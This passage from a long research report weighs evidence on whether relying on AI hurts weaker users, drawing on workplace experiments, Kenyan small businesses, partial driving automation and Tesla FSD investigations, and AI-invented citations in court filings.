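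Higher ratings also didn't mean that agents solved more problems. After 38% of chats, customers came back about the same issue within three days. The AI didn't clearly change this rate except among the strongest agents, for whom it rose by 0.9 percentage points. Alibaba's rules limited what any agent could offer, so the AI may have made weak agents faster and more pleasant to deal with without giving them better solutions.

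Ni and colleagues found no sign that the AI was less accurate for weaker agents. They compared its diagnosis of each problem with the category the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The two matched about as often for the weakest agents as for the strongest.

They also checked whether agents used fewer of the suggestions that didn't match:

| Agents | Used the suggestion when it matched | Used it when it didn't match |
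|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| Strongest fifth | 19.7% | 15.5% |

The gaps of 3.4 and 4.2 points are similar, and Ni and colleagues see no evidence that strong agents were better at detecting errors. But in relative terms, a mismatch reduced use by about a fifth among the strongest agents and only about a twelfth among the weakest. The measure probably also misses the errors that matter most here, because an agent who believes a wrong diagnosis may record it as the customer's problem, and the chat then counts as a match.

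The strongest agents' customers became less satisfied even though these agents used the AI least. Ni and colleagues suspect that the AI made it harder for these agents to handle several chats at once. When they used it, they seem to have spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer, and they took longer to reply. More of their customers also came back within ten minutes. The study did not use these measures to sort the agents, so luck in the earlier ratings is a less likely explanation for them. If Ni and colleagues are right, an AI can harm skilled workers without persuading them of anything false.

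### A task beyond the AI's ability

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants some tasks that suited GPT-4 and one deliberately chosen to be beyond its ability. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the suitable tasks than those without it. The other task was a business case in which the figures seemed to support one recommendation, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so.

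The experiment with consultants is strong evidence that people follow an AI into mistakes they would not have made alone. But the AI was weak where the consultants were strong, so the harm didn't come from a shared weakness. The AI could only cause a wrong answer when the consultant would otherwise have solved the case.

The experiment used the 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might well solve the same case. The result is still relevant to tasks that current models get wrong, especially since GPT-4 was so useful on the other work. Consultants who had seen it do well there had little reason to expect it to fail on a similar-looking task.

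### Business advice in Kenya

Weaker users did lose from AI assistance in an experiment with small businesses in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements. The owners ran businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year.

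Half of the owners could ask a GPT-4 adviser about their business over WhatsApp as often as they liked. It usually replied with three to five practical suggestions, and owners could type a suggestion's number for more detail. The researchers warned them that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to implement. The other half, the control group, got links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business, so the control group effectively had no help.

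Over the next two months or so, owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys, and the researchers combined the figures into an index. They classed owners as low or high performers according to whether they had been below or above the median on this index before the experiment. These are the estimates from the February 2024 version of the paper, in standard deviations:

| Owners | Effect of the AI adviser | 95% confidence interval |
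|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| High performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between high and low | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

Low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the AI adviser, and high performers may have done about 15% better. The gain is less certain than the loss because its interval includes zero. *Management Science* later published the work as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, with similar percentages and a difference between the groups of just over 0.20 standard deviations.

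Low performance is not quite the same as low skill, because a capable owner with no savings and a shop on a quiet street would count as a low performer. All the figures are also owners' self-reported earnings.

### Harder questions or worse choices

The February 2024 version concluded that low performers did worse because they asked the AI for help with harder problems. This largely fits the worry that people rely on AI most where both they and the AI are weak.

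Otis and colleagues measured difficulty by comparing each question's wording with two reference questions, one about a business in desperate trouble and the other about a business with few problems. One of the hardest questions came from an owner whose losses were bankrupting the business, and one of the easiest from the owner of a thriving cereal shop who wanted to expand. Low performers' questions were harder by 0.22 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.47, so there may have been no difference. When the researchers counted each message separately, the difference was 0.25, and the interval barely excluded zero (0.01 to 0.49).

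Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret. Low performers are by definition the owners who were earning less, so they would naturally describe more trouble. In their explanation, the researchers also assumed, without testing it, that the AI gave worse advice about troubled businesses.

In a later revision, Otis and colleagues abandoned this explanation. They found that low and high performers asked about similar topics and received similar advice. They also trained a classifier to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was a low or high performer. It was right 49.2% of the time, and 48.2% when it used the AI's answers instead. Always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time.

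This doesn't fully refute the earlier explanation, because a question about rescuing a shop and one about expanding it can both be classified as marketing. But the classifier would probably have detected a large difference in how desperate the questions were, so any real difference is likely to be small.

The two groups did differ in the changes they made to their businesses. Otis and colleagues searched the owners' descriptions of these changes for certain words. The figures below combine the control group's averages from their online appendix with their estimates of the AI's effect.

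| Share of owners who mentioned | Low performers, without AI | Low performers, with AI | High performers, without AI | High performers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts or advertising | 41% | 53% | 55% | 50% |
| The AI itself | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 11% |

High performers seem to have used the AI to find changes that suited their business. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* cites a cybercafé owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who began selling cold sodas to waiting customers. Low performers were more likely to follow generic advice to cut prices or advertise, which loses money if it doesn't bring in enough customers. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise "as a complement to AI access".

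This explanation has better evidence than the first, but it leaves a good deal unexplained. Discounts or advertising came up slightly more often among high performers without the AI than among low performers with it. So these can't be bad ideas in general, though they may suit a busy shop better than a struggling one.

The shift toward discounts and advertising was also too small to account for the whole loss. The AI led about 12 in every 100 low performers to mention either one when they otherwise wouldn't have. For those owners alone to lower the whole group's income by 8% to 10%, each would have had to lose roughly 70% to 80% of their own. Some owners who would have cut prices anyway may have cut them further on the AI's advice, and others may have made bad choices that a search for these words would miss.

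### What the new explanation changes

Under the revised explanation, the experiment supports neither of the first two claims. It would have supported both if low-performing owners had lost money because they took harder problems to the AI. About 88% of low performers and 84% of high performers messaged the AI at least once, and the typical user in each group sent eight or nine messages, so low performers didn't clearly rely on it more. The AI also gave both groups much the same mixture of suggestions.

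Low performers didn't follow the AI's advice more closely either. Words in the AI's advice to an owner were more likely to appear in that owner's account of what had changed, and this effect was slightly stronger among high performers. The experiment therefore mainly supports the third claim as a comparison between people. Weaker owners seem to have been worse at telling which suggestions would hurt their business.

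It is less clear why weak workers lost in Kenya and gained at Alibaba. One likely reason is that the Alibaba assistant offered a short reply to a routine problem, within rules that prevented most serious mistakes. A customer could also object at once to a wrong diagnosis. The typical Kenyan owner who used the adviser received about 15 suggestions, had to choose among them and might have needed weeks to find out whether a price cut had worked. The members of the public who used chatbots for medical scenarios also had trouble choosing among suggestions. Relying on AI harms people only if it leaves them worse off than their alternative. Low performers in Kenya could have carried on much as before, which apparently would have been better than following the advice they picked.

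### Whether relying on AI keeps beginners weak

Workers who gain from AI now could lose later if using it stops them from learning. Suppose a beginner gets 30% of hard tasks right and hands them all to an AI that gets 60% right. Her accuracy rises immediately by 30 percentage points. But if a year of practice would have brought her to 70%, relying on the AI will leave her ten points worse off after that year, unless the AI has improved.

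Shen and Tamkin studied how AI affects learning in an experiment with 52 programmers. More than half had at least seven years of experience, but none of them knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half of them could use an assistant built on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, programmers who had used the AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

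The AI could write complete and correct code for both tasks, so it was not weak here. But the quiz covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which are the skills a programmer needs to catch an AI's mistakes. The third claim could therefore become true of someone who never learns to check the AI's work, even if it is false when she begins using AI. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is unclear whether the gap would last.

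How people used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal:

| How programmers used the AI | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the code to it | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two and ended up leaving all the code to it | 35% | 22 minutes |
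| Repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors | 24% | 31 minutes |

These differences may not be due to the AI, because each group was small and the programmers chose how to use it. Someone curious about a new library, for example, will probably ask more questions and also remember more.

Two other experiments found similar gaps. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI finished one task in about half the time, but only 48% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately afterwards, compared with 85% of students without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The second comparison is weaker evidence of harm, because people who were worse at the puzzles may have been more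 likely to ask.

AI doesn't always hinder learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. Students who used an AI with a structured guide to prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI than students who had only lecture slides. Those who used the AI without the guide did about as well as the slides group. In another trial in the review, dental students who had ChatGPT and training videos for a week did better on an unassisted test of practical skills than students who had only the videos.

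There is also some evidence that workers learn from AI assistance. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that when the customer support AI was down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before its introduction. Its suggestions had shown them how good agents handled the same problems, and they apparently remembered some of it.

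## Observation of drivers: when driver assistance is used and when it fails

The workplace experiments mostly compared weak workers with strong ones. Driving makes it easier to compare a person with herself, because the same person drives better on a clear morning than when she is tired or has the sun in her eyes. If her car has partial driving automation, she can switch it on and off several times in one trip, and cameras can record when she does.

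The standard scale of automation runs from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car does. Level 2, or partial driving automation, combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed and a gap to the car in front, with lane centring, which steers. Some Level 2 systems require the driver to hold the wheel, and others let her take her hands off on certain roads. She has to supervise all of them, including, despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD).

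A driver can rely on a driver assistance system by switching it on and by no longer watching what it does. She catches an error if she takes over in time. Without the system, she would usually drive by hand, but if she is tired she might stop and rest.

### Glare, fog and dust

Supervision works best when the driver and the car miss different hazards. Suppose each misses one hazard in 50. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one hazard in 2,500. If they always miss the same hazards, for example because low sun dazzles them both, both will miss one in 50, and the driver's supervision adds nothing.

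FSD depends entirely on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and developed software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether this software works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the problem or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla began improving the software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

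In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Chakraborty (2026) reports that the analysis covers 3.2 million cars and that NHTSA must complete one before it can seek a recall. NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in July. In the latest public step, in August, it gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA had announced no finding by then.

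These crashes show how the weaknesses of the driver and the AI can overlap, but not how often they do. NHTSA selected the crashes because visibility was poor, so they can't show that FSD makes more mistakes in glare than in clear weather. They also don't show how often people driving by hand crash in the same glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a crash rate for glare would also require knowing how much of that mileage was in glare. There may have been more than nine crashes, since gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to find them all.

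A dazzled driver knows that she can't see, so she can slow down, but in these crashes the car apparently carried on with a dazzled camera as it would have with a clear view.

The overlap doesn't extend to all bad weather either. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility to exclude conditions that the car's own equipment can handle. A footnote gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples, because the car has wipers and headlights.

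### Pedestrians in the dark

Darkness was a serious problem for an older technology, automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the car is about to hit something. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, compares nearly 1,500 pedestrian crashes involving cars with and without a version that detects pedestrians. This version reduced the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. It reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

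This is good evidence for the second claim, since people also see badly on unlit roads, and three quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. But the breakdown by lighting comes from a subset of nearly 650 crashes, so the study could have missed a small benefit in the dark.

The technology has since improved. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports tests by AAA, the American motoring association, in which cars avoided a robotic pedestrian at night in 60% of cases in 2025, up from none in 2019. The 2025 tests used only four vehicles, which approached at 25 mph, so they did not measure how well the systems work on faster roads. IIHS had found no benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, in any light.

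Sensors don't have to share the weakness of human eyes in the dark. In track tests by IIHS, the one car that used only radar did essentially as well in darkness as in daylight, because radar doesn't need light, though it was also the worst of the eight cars in daylight. High-visibility clothing, which is meant to help drivers see roadside workers, can make braking systems miss them. When AAA dressed the robot in this clothing, the effect on the systems at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

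None of this bears on the first claim, because drivers don't choose when emergency braking is active. It is also a backup for a driver who is still in control. If it fails to spot a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, unless having it has made her less careful. A Level 2 system that fails in the dark can do more harm, because it is already controlling the steering and speed.

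### Use in difficult conditions

The most detailed evidence on when drivers switch automation on comes from a project summarised by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), a research charity. Thirty people in Utah each commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five car models with Level 2 automation. None had used such a system before. The researchers trained them and encouraged them to use it on the motorway as often as they felt comfortable. On one random day a week, they had to drive without it. Cameras filmed the road, the driver and the dashboard.

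The researchers counted the poor conditions present at each moment, such as slow traffic, bad weather, roadworks or emergency vehicles. Drivers used automation more than 70% of the time overall, but less when there was one poor condition and less still when there were two or more. If driving is harder in such conditions, this contradicts the first claim. Bad weather can make the systems switch themselves off, but the researchers rarely saw that happen, so drivers seem to have chosen to use automation less.

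Slow traffic was by far the easiest of these conditions to encounter on a commute, and it was the most common in the recordings. Drivers see poorly in fog, but they don't necessarily drive badly in slow traffic, even though it demands attention. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people take over when a road looks demanding than that they take over where they are weak.

The drivers had also just learned what their cars could and couldn't do, but other owners may hear something different. In its July letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements about FSD and asked Tesla whether they were accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that the system could drive in whiteout conditions. In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight that it could operate in all conditions. An owner who believes these statements has little reason to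 switch FSD off when she can't see well.

What owners say they would do agrees with how the commuters behaved. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), 1,260 regular users of Level 2 systems watched videos of motorway driving. They were more likely to say they would steer when passing a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line than when the road was clear. But they were watching a screen, alert and with a clear view of the danger.

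### Tired drivers

Tiredness is a better test of the first claim, because it weakens the driver without making the road look more dangerous. The Utah researchers looked for yawning, heavy eyelids and nodding heads. Drivers showed more of these signs with automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand, but not detectably more than on days when the researchers had forbidden automation.

If automation made people tired, they should have looked more tired with it on than on the days when they were forbidden to use it. The pattern fits better with drivers switching it on when they were already tired. Suppose a driver is tired for ten of 100 hours of driving, and has automation on for nine of those ten hours and 61 of the other 90.

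| Situation | Hours | Tired hours | Share of time tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 70 | 9 | 13% |
| Driving by hand, by choice | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| The same 100 hours with automation forbidden | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The first two rows differ a lot and the first and third differ only a little, even though automation has no effect on how tired she is. A study of 30 people could easily detect the large difference and miss the small one. It could also have missed an effect if automation made drivers slightly more tired.

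But the same numbers could come from a driver who pays no attention to how tired she is. She might take the wheel whenever traffic gets difficult, and difficult traffic might keep her awake. She would then yawn mostly during the dull hours with automation on. The researchers favour an explanation of this kind, and their data on text messages support it. Drivers texted more with automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand, but not detectably more than on days when automation was forbidden. Tiredness is unlikely to make people text more, but an easy road could explain both the texting and the yawning.

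To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare similar stretches of road and check whether drivers looked tired just before they switched automation on. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a larger study that could do this. The study, run with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, follows more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each. One of its questions is whether drivers deliberately switch on Level 2 systems when they are becoming drowsy. The foundation's project page still had no results in July 2026.

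The Utah study may also have missed the drivers who matter most for this question. It analysed only daylight commutes on motorways. Its participants were aged 18 to 55, had had no at-fault accident in the previous two years, and knew that a camera was filming them. People driving home alone late at night, without a camera, might behave quite differently.

Even drivers who would switch on automation when tired may not do so, because they may not notice that they are tired. AAA's *Asleep At the Wheel* describes an experiment in which 75% of drivers who rated their drowsiness as low were moderately or severely drowsy. When people had their eyes closed for at least 15 seconds in a minute, one in four still gave a low rating.

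The car could instead prompt the driver to use driver assistance. *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (MobileSyrup, September 2025) reported a message that appears when a Tesla drifts in its lane and suggests letting FSD assist "so you can stay focused". According to Futurism, the car also recommends FSD when it detects that the driver is drowsy. Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, a page of the owner's manual, instead suggests that drivers consider stopping to rest. If drivers follow the new messages, the first claim will become true of them because of how the car is designed, but nobody has published figures on how many do.

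Whether that would be harmful depends on what the driver would have done otherwise. In the experiment that AAA describes, people who recognised that they were extremely drowsy still turned down 75% of their chances to take a break. Someone like that would otherwise be driving by hand while half asleep, so a car that at least stays in its lane could be an improvement. It is clearly worse for someone who would have pulled over. Videos of people asleep in moving Teslas don't show whether automation is harmful, since the same people might have fallen asleep at the wheel of an ordinary car and left the road.

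Some drivers are also weaker than others, but there seem to be no good data on whether older, newly qualified or nervous drivers use Level 2 systems more than other drivers do. The closest evidence comes from surveys. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that drivers' preferences had shifted towards Level 2, but this doesn't show who switches the system on, or when.

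### How often drivers have to step in

The third claim depends on how many of the car's mistakes drivers catch, and these mistakes are frequent in heavy traffic. For AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), testers drove five cars with Level 2 systems for 1,708 miles on busy motorways around Los Angeles. They recorded 533 occasions when the system did something abnormal or unsafe, one every 3.2 miles or 9.1 minutes, and intervened in 85% of them.

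The most common problem was a poor response to another car cutting in. Others were less alarming, such as failing to move off again after a stop. The table shows the average distance between problems for the two kinds of system.

| Type of problem | Hands-on systems (three cars) | Hands-off systems (two cars) |
|---|---|---|
| Any problem | 2.3 miles | 7.2 miles |
| Poor response to a car cutting in | 6.7 miles | 15.0 miles |
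| Poor lane centring | 8.4 miles | 22.9 miles |
| Car did not move off after stopping | 14.6 miles | 688.5 miles |

The hands-off systems look about three times as good, but the count leaves out 126 requests for the driver to put her hands back on the wheel. These requests came every 5.5 miles, often where lane markings were worn or the road curved at higher speeds. Including them would bring the hands-off systems to one interruption every 3.1 miles. A request is much better than an unannounced mistake, though, because it shows the driver where the system is weak before anything goes wrong. Most language models gave no such warning in the tests described earlier.

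Heavy traffic in Los Angeles also counts against the second claim. Drivers have little time to react when a car cuts in, but the testers, who were alert, could deal with situations that the systems handled badly, just as some consultants could solve the business case that GPT-4 got wrong.

The test can't show how many mistakes an ordinary driver would miss, because the testers' job was to watch for problems and the data include only problems they noticed.

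### Attention over weeks of use

Ordinary drivers seem to watch less closely as they get used to the system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) followed ten people who drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system for a month. By the end, according to the corrected figures, the drivers were more than three times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, which that system doesn't permit.

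Automation may not be responsible for all of this. In the Utah study, drivers also used their phones more each week, but the increase was about the same whether automation was on or off. They may have become used to the car, or to the camera. The study could show this only because it included days when drivers were forbidden to use automation, and the Volvo study had no such days. It is harder to explain without automation why drivers took their hands off the wheel, because a car without lane centring soon drifts out of its lane.

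The Utah drivers also triggered more warnings over the weeks for not holding the wheel or not watching the road. Some rarely got one, while others got nearly two a minute and silenced them with a light touch on the wheel or a glance ahead.

None of these studies compares how well the same driver catches the car's mistakes when she is weak and when she is strong. A rough calculation suggests tiredness could matter a great deal. The Los Angeles testers had to step in every 10.8 minutes on average. If a severely drowsy driver has her eyes shut for 15 seconds of every minute, and the car's mistakes come at random, her eyes will be shut at the start of about one in four mistakes, or one every 43 minutes. Heavy traffic would probably keep her more alert than that, and the car would make fewer mistakes on an empty road.

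### Warnings and the cost of taking over

A driver who isn't watching closely depends on the car's alerts to know when to take over, but some cars alert drivers poorly. AAA's testers found that drivers could miss the icons and sounds that signal that the system has switched off, particularly while looking at the road. A driver who misses them may believe that the car is still steering.

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of FSD's "degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. It suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known the system was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. By December 2025, a separate NHTSA investigation of FSD covered 62 complaints. According to the Canadian radio station CKOM, many drivers in that investigation who had been in accidents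 said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

Of the evidence from the road, the poor-visibility crashes come closest to direct evidence for the third claim. A driver facing into the sun may be unable to see a stopped car that the cameras have also missed, and without an alert she has no way to know it is there. But NHTSA hasn't published what each driver could see or where she was looking. Some drivers may have had a clear enough view to see the danger if they had been looking.

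Drivers can also notice a problem and still hesitate to correct it. In the IIHS survey, some owners had systems that keep working when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, and others had systems whose lane centring cuts out. When shown the trailer on the lane line, owners of the first kind of system were 40% less likely than the others to say they would leave their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving. One possible reason is that repeatedly switching the system back on is a nuisance. The owners also differed in other ways, including the make of their car. Still, skill at spotting danger probably does not explain their different answers, since most owners of both kinds of system believed, rightly or wrongly, that their system stayed on when they steered.

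## Court filings and surveys: people without a lawyer or a doctor

Someone with a court date and no lawyer often has no alternative to AI as simple as a driver taking the wheel of a car she doesn't trust. Because courts publish their decisions, they have also produced the largest public collection of AI errors that users didn't catch.

### The database of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total at 2,334 as of 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter.

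Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. But some of the decline may be due to delays in finding decisions. Earlier in the year, he told Scientific American for *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that the number had plateaued at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. The counts for both quarters he could have meant are now above 430, so he has probably kept finding older decisions, and the latest figures may rise too.

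Most of the cases involve self-represented litigants. The table combines figures from UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a count of 50 consecutive entries in Charlotin's database, and a separate British collection described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

| Collection | Self-represented | Lawyers | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,058 US cases, to early June 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | – |
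| 50 entries from all countries, 31 March to 8 April 2026 | 70% | 30% | – |
| 100 UK entries, to October 2026 | 64% | 18% | 18% |

The British collection includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Its self-represented group also includes companies without lawyers and lawyers representing themselves.

### What the errors cost litigants

Gunnarsson, the web developer with the pandemic grants, had £12,918 at stake, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC*. He would have lost the appeal even without the three invented decisions, so they seem to have harmed him little beyond drawing the judges' criticism.

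Other litigants have faced worse consequences. In *Holloway v Beckles*, a dispute over a lease, the leaseholders cited three cases that didn't exist. Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First-tier Tribunal Property Chamber and Upper Tribunal LC* (2026) reports that the tribunal considered this unintentional, but treated their carelessness as a reason to doubt their evidence and ordered them to pay the extra costs the fake cases had caused. An Oregon court dismissed a petition because of its fabricated citations, according to one of the 50 entries in Charlotin's database.

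Fines are rare for people without lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found at least 24 such fines in the United States since mid-2023, the largest over $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that invented material was often one of several reasons for a penalty, since many of these litigants were also bringing vexatious cases.

Some litigants didn't know that the cases they cited were fake. Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal* describes a woman who cited nine invented decisions when she appealed against a £3,265 tax penalty, and the judge accepted that she hadn't known. Others apparently never checked what the AI had written. City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC* reports on a former restaurateur who sent AI-written arguments to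 a tribunal without reviewing them. Some of the cases in them were invented, and others were real but didn't support his point.

### Lawyers who missed the same errors

Lawyers appear in the database often enough to show that legal skill is not enough to catch invented cases. An immigration barrister in Britain cited 12 authorities in one appeal. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Barrister risks disciplinary action over citing entirely fictitious AI-generated cases*, the judge found that several didn't exist and others didn't support his argument. When the judge asked him to point to the relevant passages, he couldn't.

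According to EIN, an immigration law information service, the tribunal then handed him the leading High Court judgment on lawyers' misuse of AI and asked him to reconsider over lunch. When he came back, he assured the judges that one of the invented cases was genuine, based on "ChatGPT research". His client's appeal failed.

Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent the error either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that didn't appear in the cases he cited. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the problem, he deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct what he had written about the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

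A lawyer can also file AI output without deciding to use AI. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University*, the solicitor's evidence was that an administrator had drafted the application with an AI feature built into ordinary legal software. The administrator then submitted it without the solicitor's knowledge, as Legal Futures reports. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to an extract quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*.

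All of these lawyers could have found out within minutes that the material was false. Their cases are evidence that skill is of little use to someone who doesn't check. But they can't show that skill makes no difference, because lawyers who caught an invented case before filing it don't appear in any database.

### Missing base rates

Self-represented people make up most of the database, but that alone doesn't show that they are more likely to miss an error. Lee warns that his figures don't establish how often different groups make mistakes. Estimating that would require knowing how many cases each group brings, how much each uses AI, and how often somebody notices a false citation.

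*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil cases in the United States, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before the release of ChatGPT to 16.9% afterwards. If the share were 16.9% in all American courts, a case brought without a lawyer would be about seven times as likely to end up in Charlotin's database as a case brought with one. But many of the database's cases come from state courts, where far more people represent themselves. If half of all cases were brought without a lawyer, the ratio would be only 1.5.

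Even a ratio of seven would have two possible explanations. Self-represented people might use AI seven times as often as lawyers and catch the same share of its errors, which would support the first claim as a comparison between people. Or both groups might use AI equally often, and self-represented people might miss seven times as many errors, which would support the third claim.

Estimates of how much self-represented people use AI vary widely. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. It flagged only one from before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026. But one detector flagged between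 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

Lawyers use AI a great deal. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI. If lawyers use AI at least as much as self-represented people, they must be catching more of its errors, since they account for fewer database entries per case. The comparison is loose, though, because a lawyer who uses AI only to shorten emails counts as a user in such surveys.

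Nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed, but a rough calculation suggests there could be many. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models write legal documents, and GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.57% of its case citations. At that rate, about half of documents citing ten cases would contain at least one such error, assuming the errors are independent.

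Cohen-Sasson counted an average of 6,423 self-represented federal cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release. If AI wrote 18% of the complaints, each cited ten cases and nobody checked them, about 570 complaints a quarter would contain a false citation. Charlotin's highest quarterly count for 2026 is 462, which covers every kind of filing, by lawyers and others, in dozens of countries. Many complaints cite far fewer than ten cases, and a newer model might invent fewer citations. Still, it seems likely that litigants remove many false citations before filing, or that judges don't remark on many of those that are filed. Removal by litigants would count against the third claim, while false citations passing without remark would support it.

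Whether errors are discovered also depends on the opposing party. HMRC had the staff and databases to look up the three decisions Gunnarsson cited overnight. Two neighbours suing each other without lawyers might never check the cases the other cites. However, judges may look harder at filings by people without lawyers, which would inflate their share of the database. Lee quotes a tribunal that called for "extreme caution" with the authorities such people cite.

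Software could do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, and a checker built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of them. Judging from its overall score, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer can identify a false alarm by looking up the case in a commercial database, but self-represented people usually don't have access to one.

### Whether litigants do better with AI

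The database can't show whether AI helps people without lawyers, because it contains only failures. Cohen-Sasson compared the results of complaints that looked AI-written with those of complaints that didn't. A complaint counted as AI-written if it scored highly on a combination of similar sentence lengths, words that language models overuse and varied vocabulary. The comparison covers complaints in civil rights cases and in a mixed group of cases under other statutes, all filed after ChatGPT's release and written without a court's standard form.

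| | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Court waived the filing fee | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

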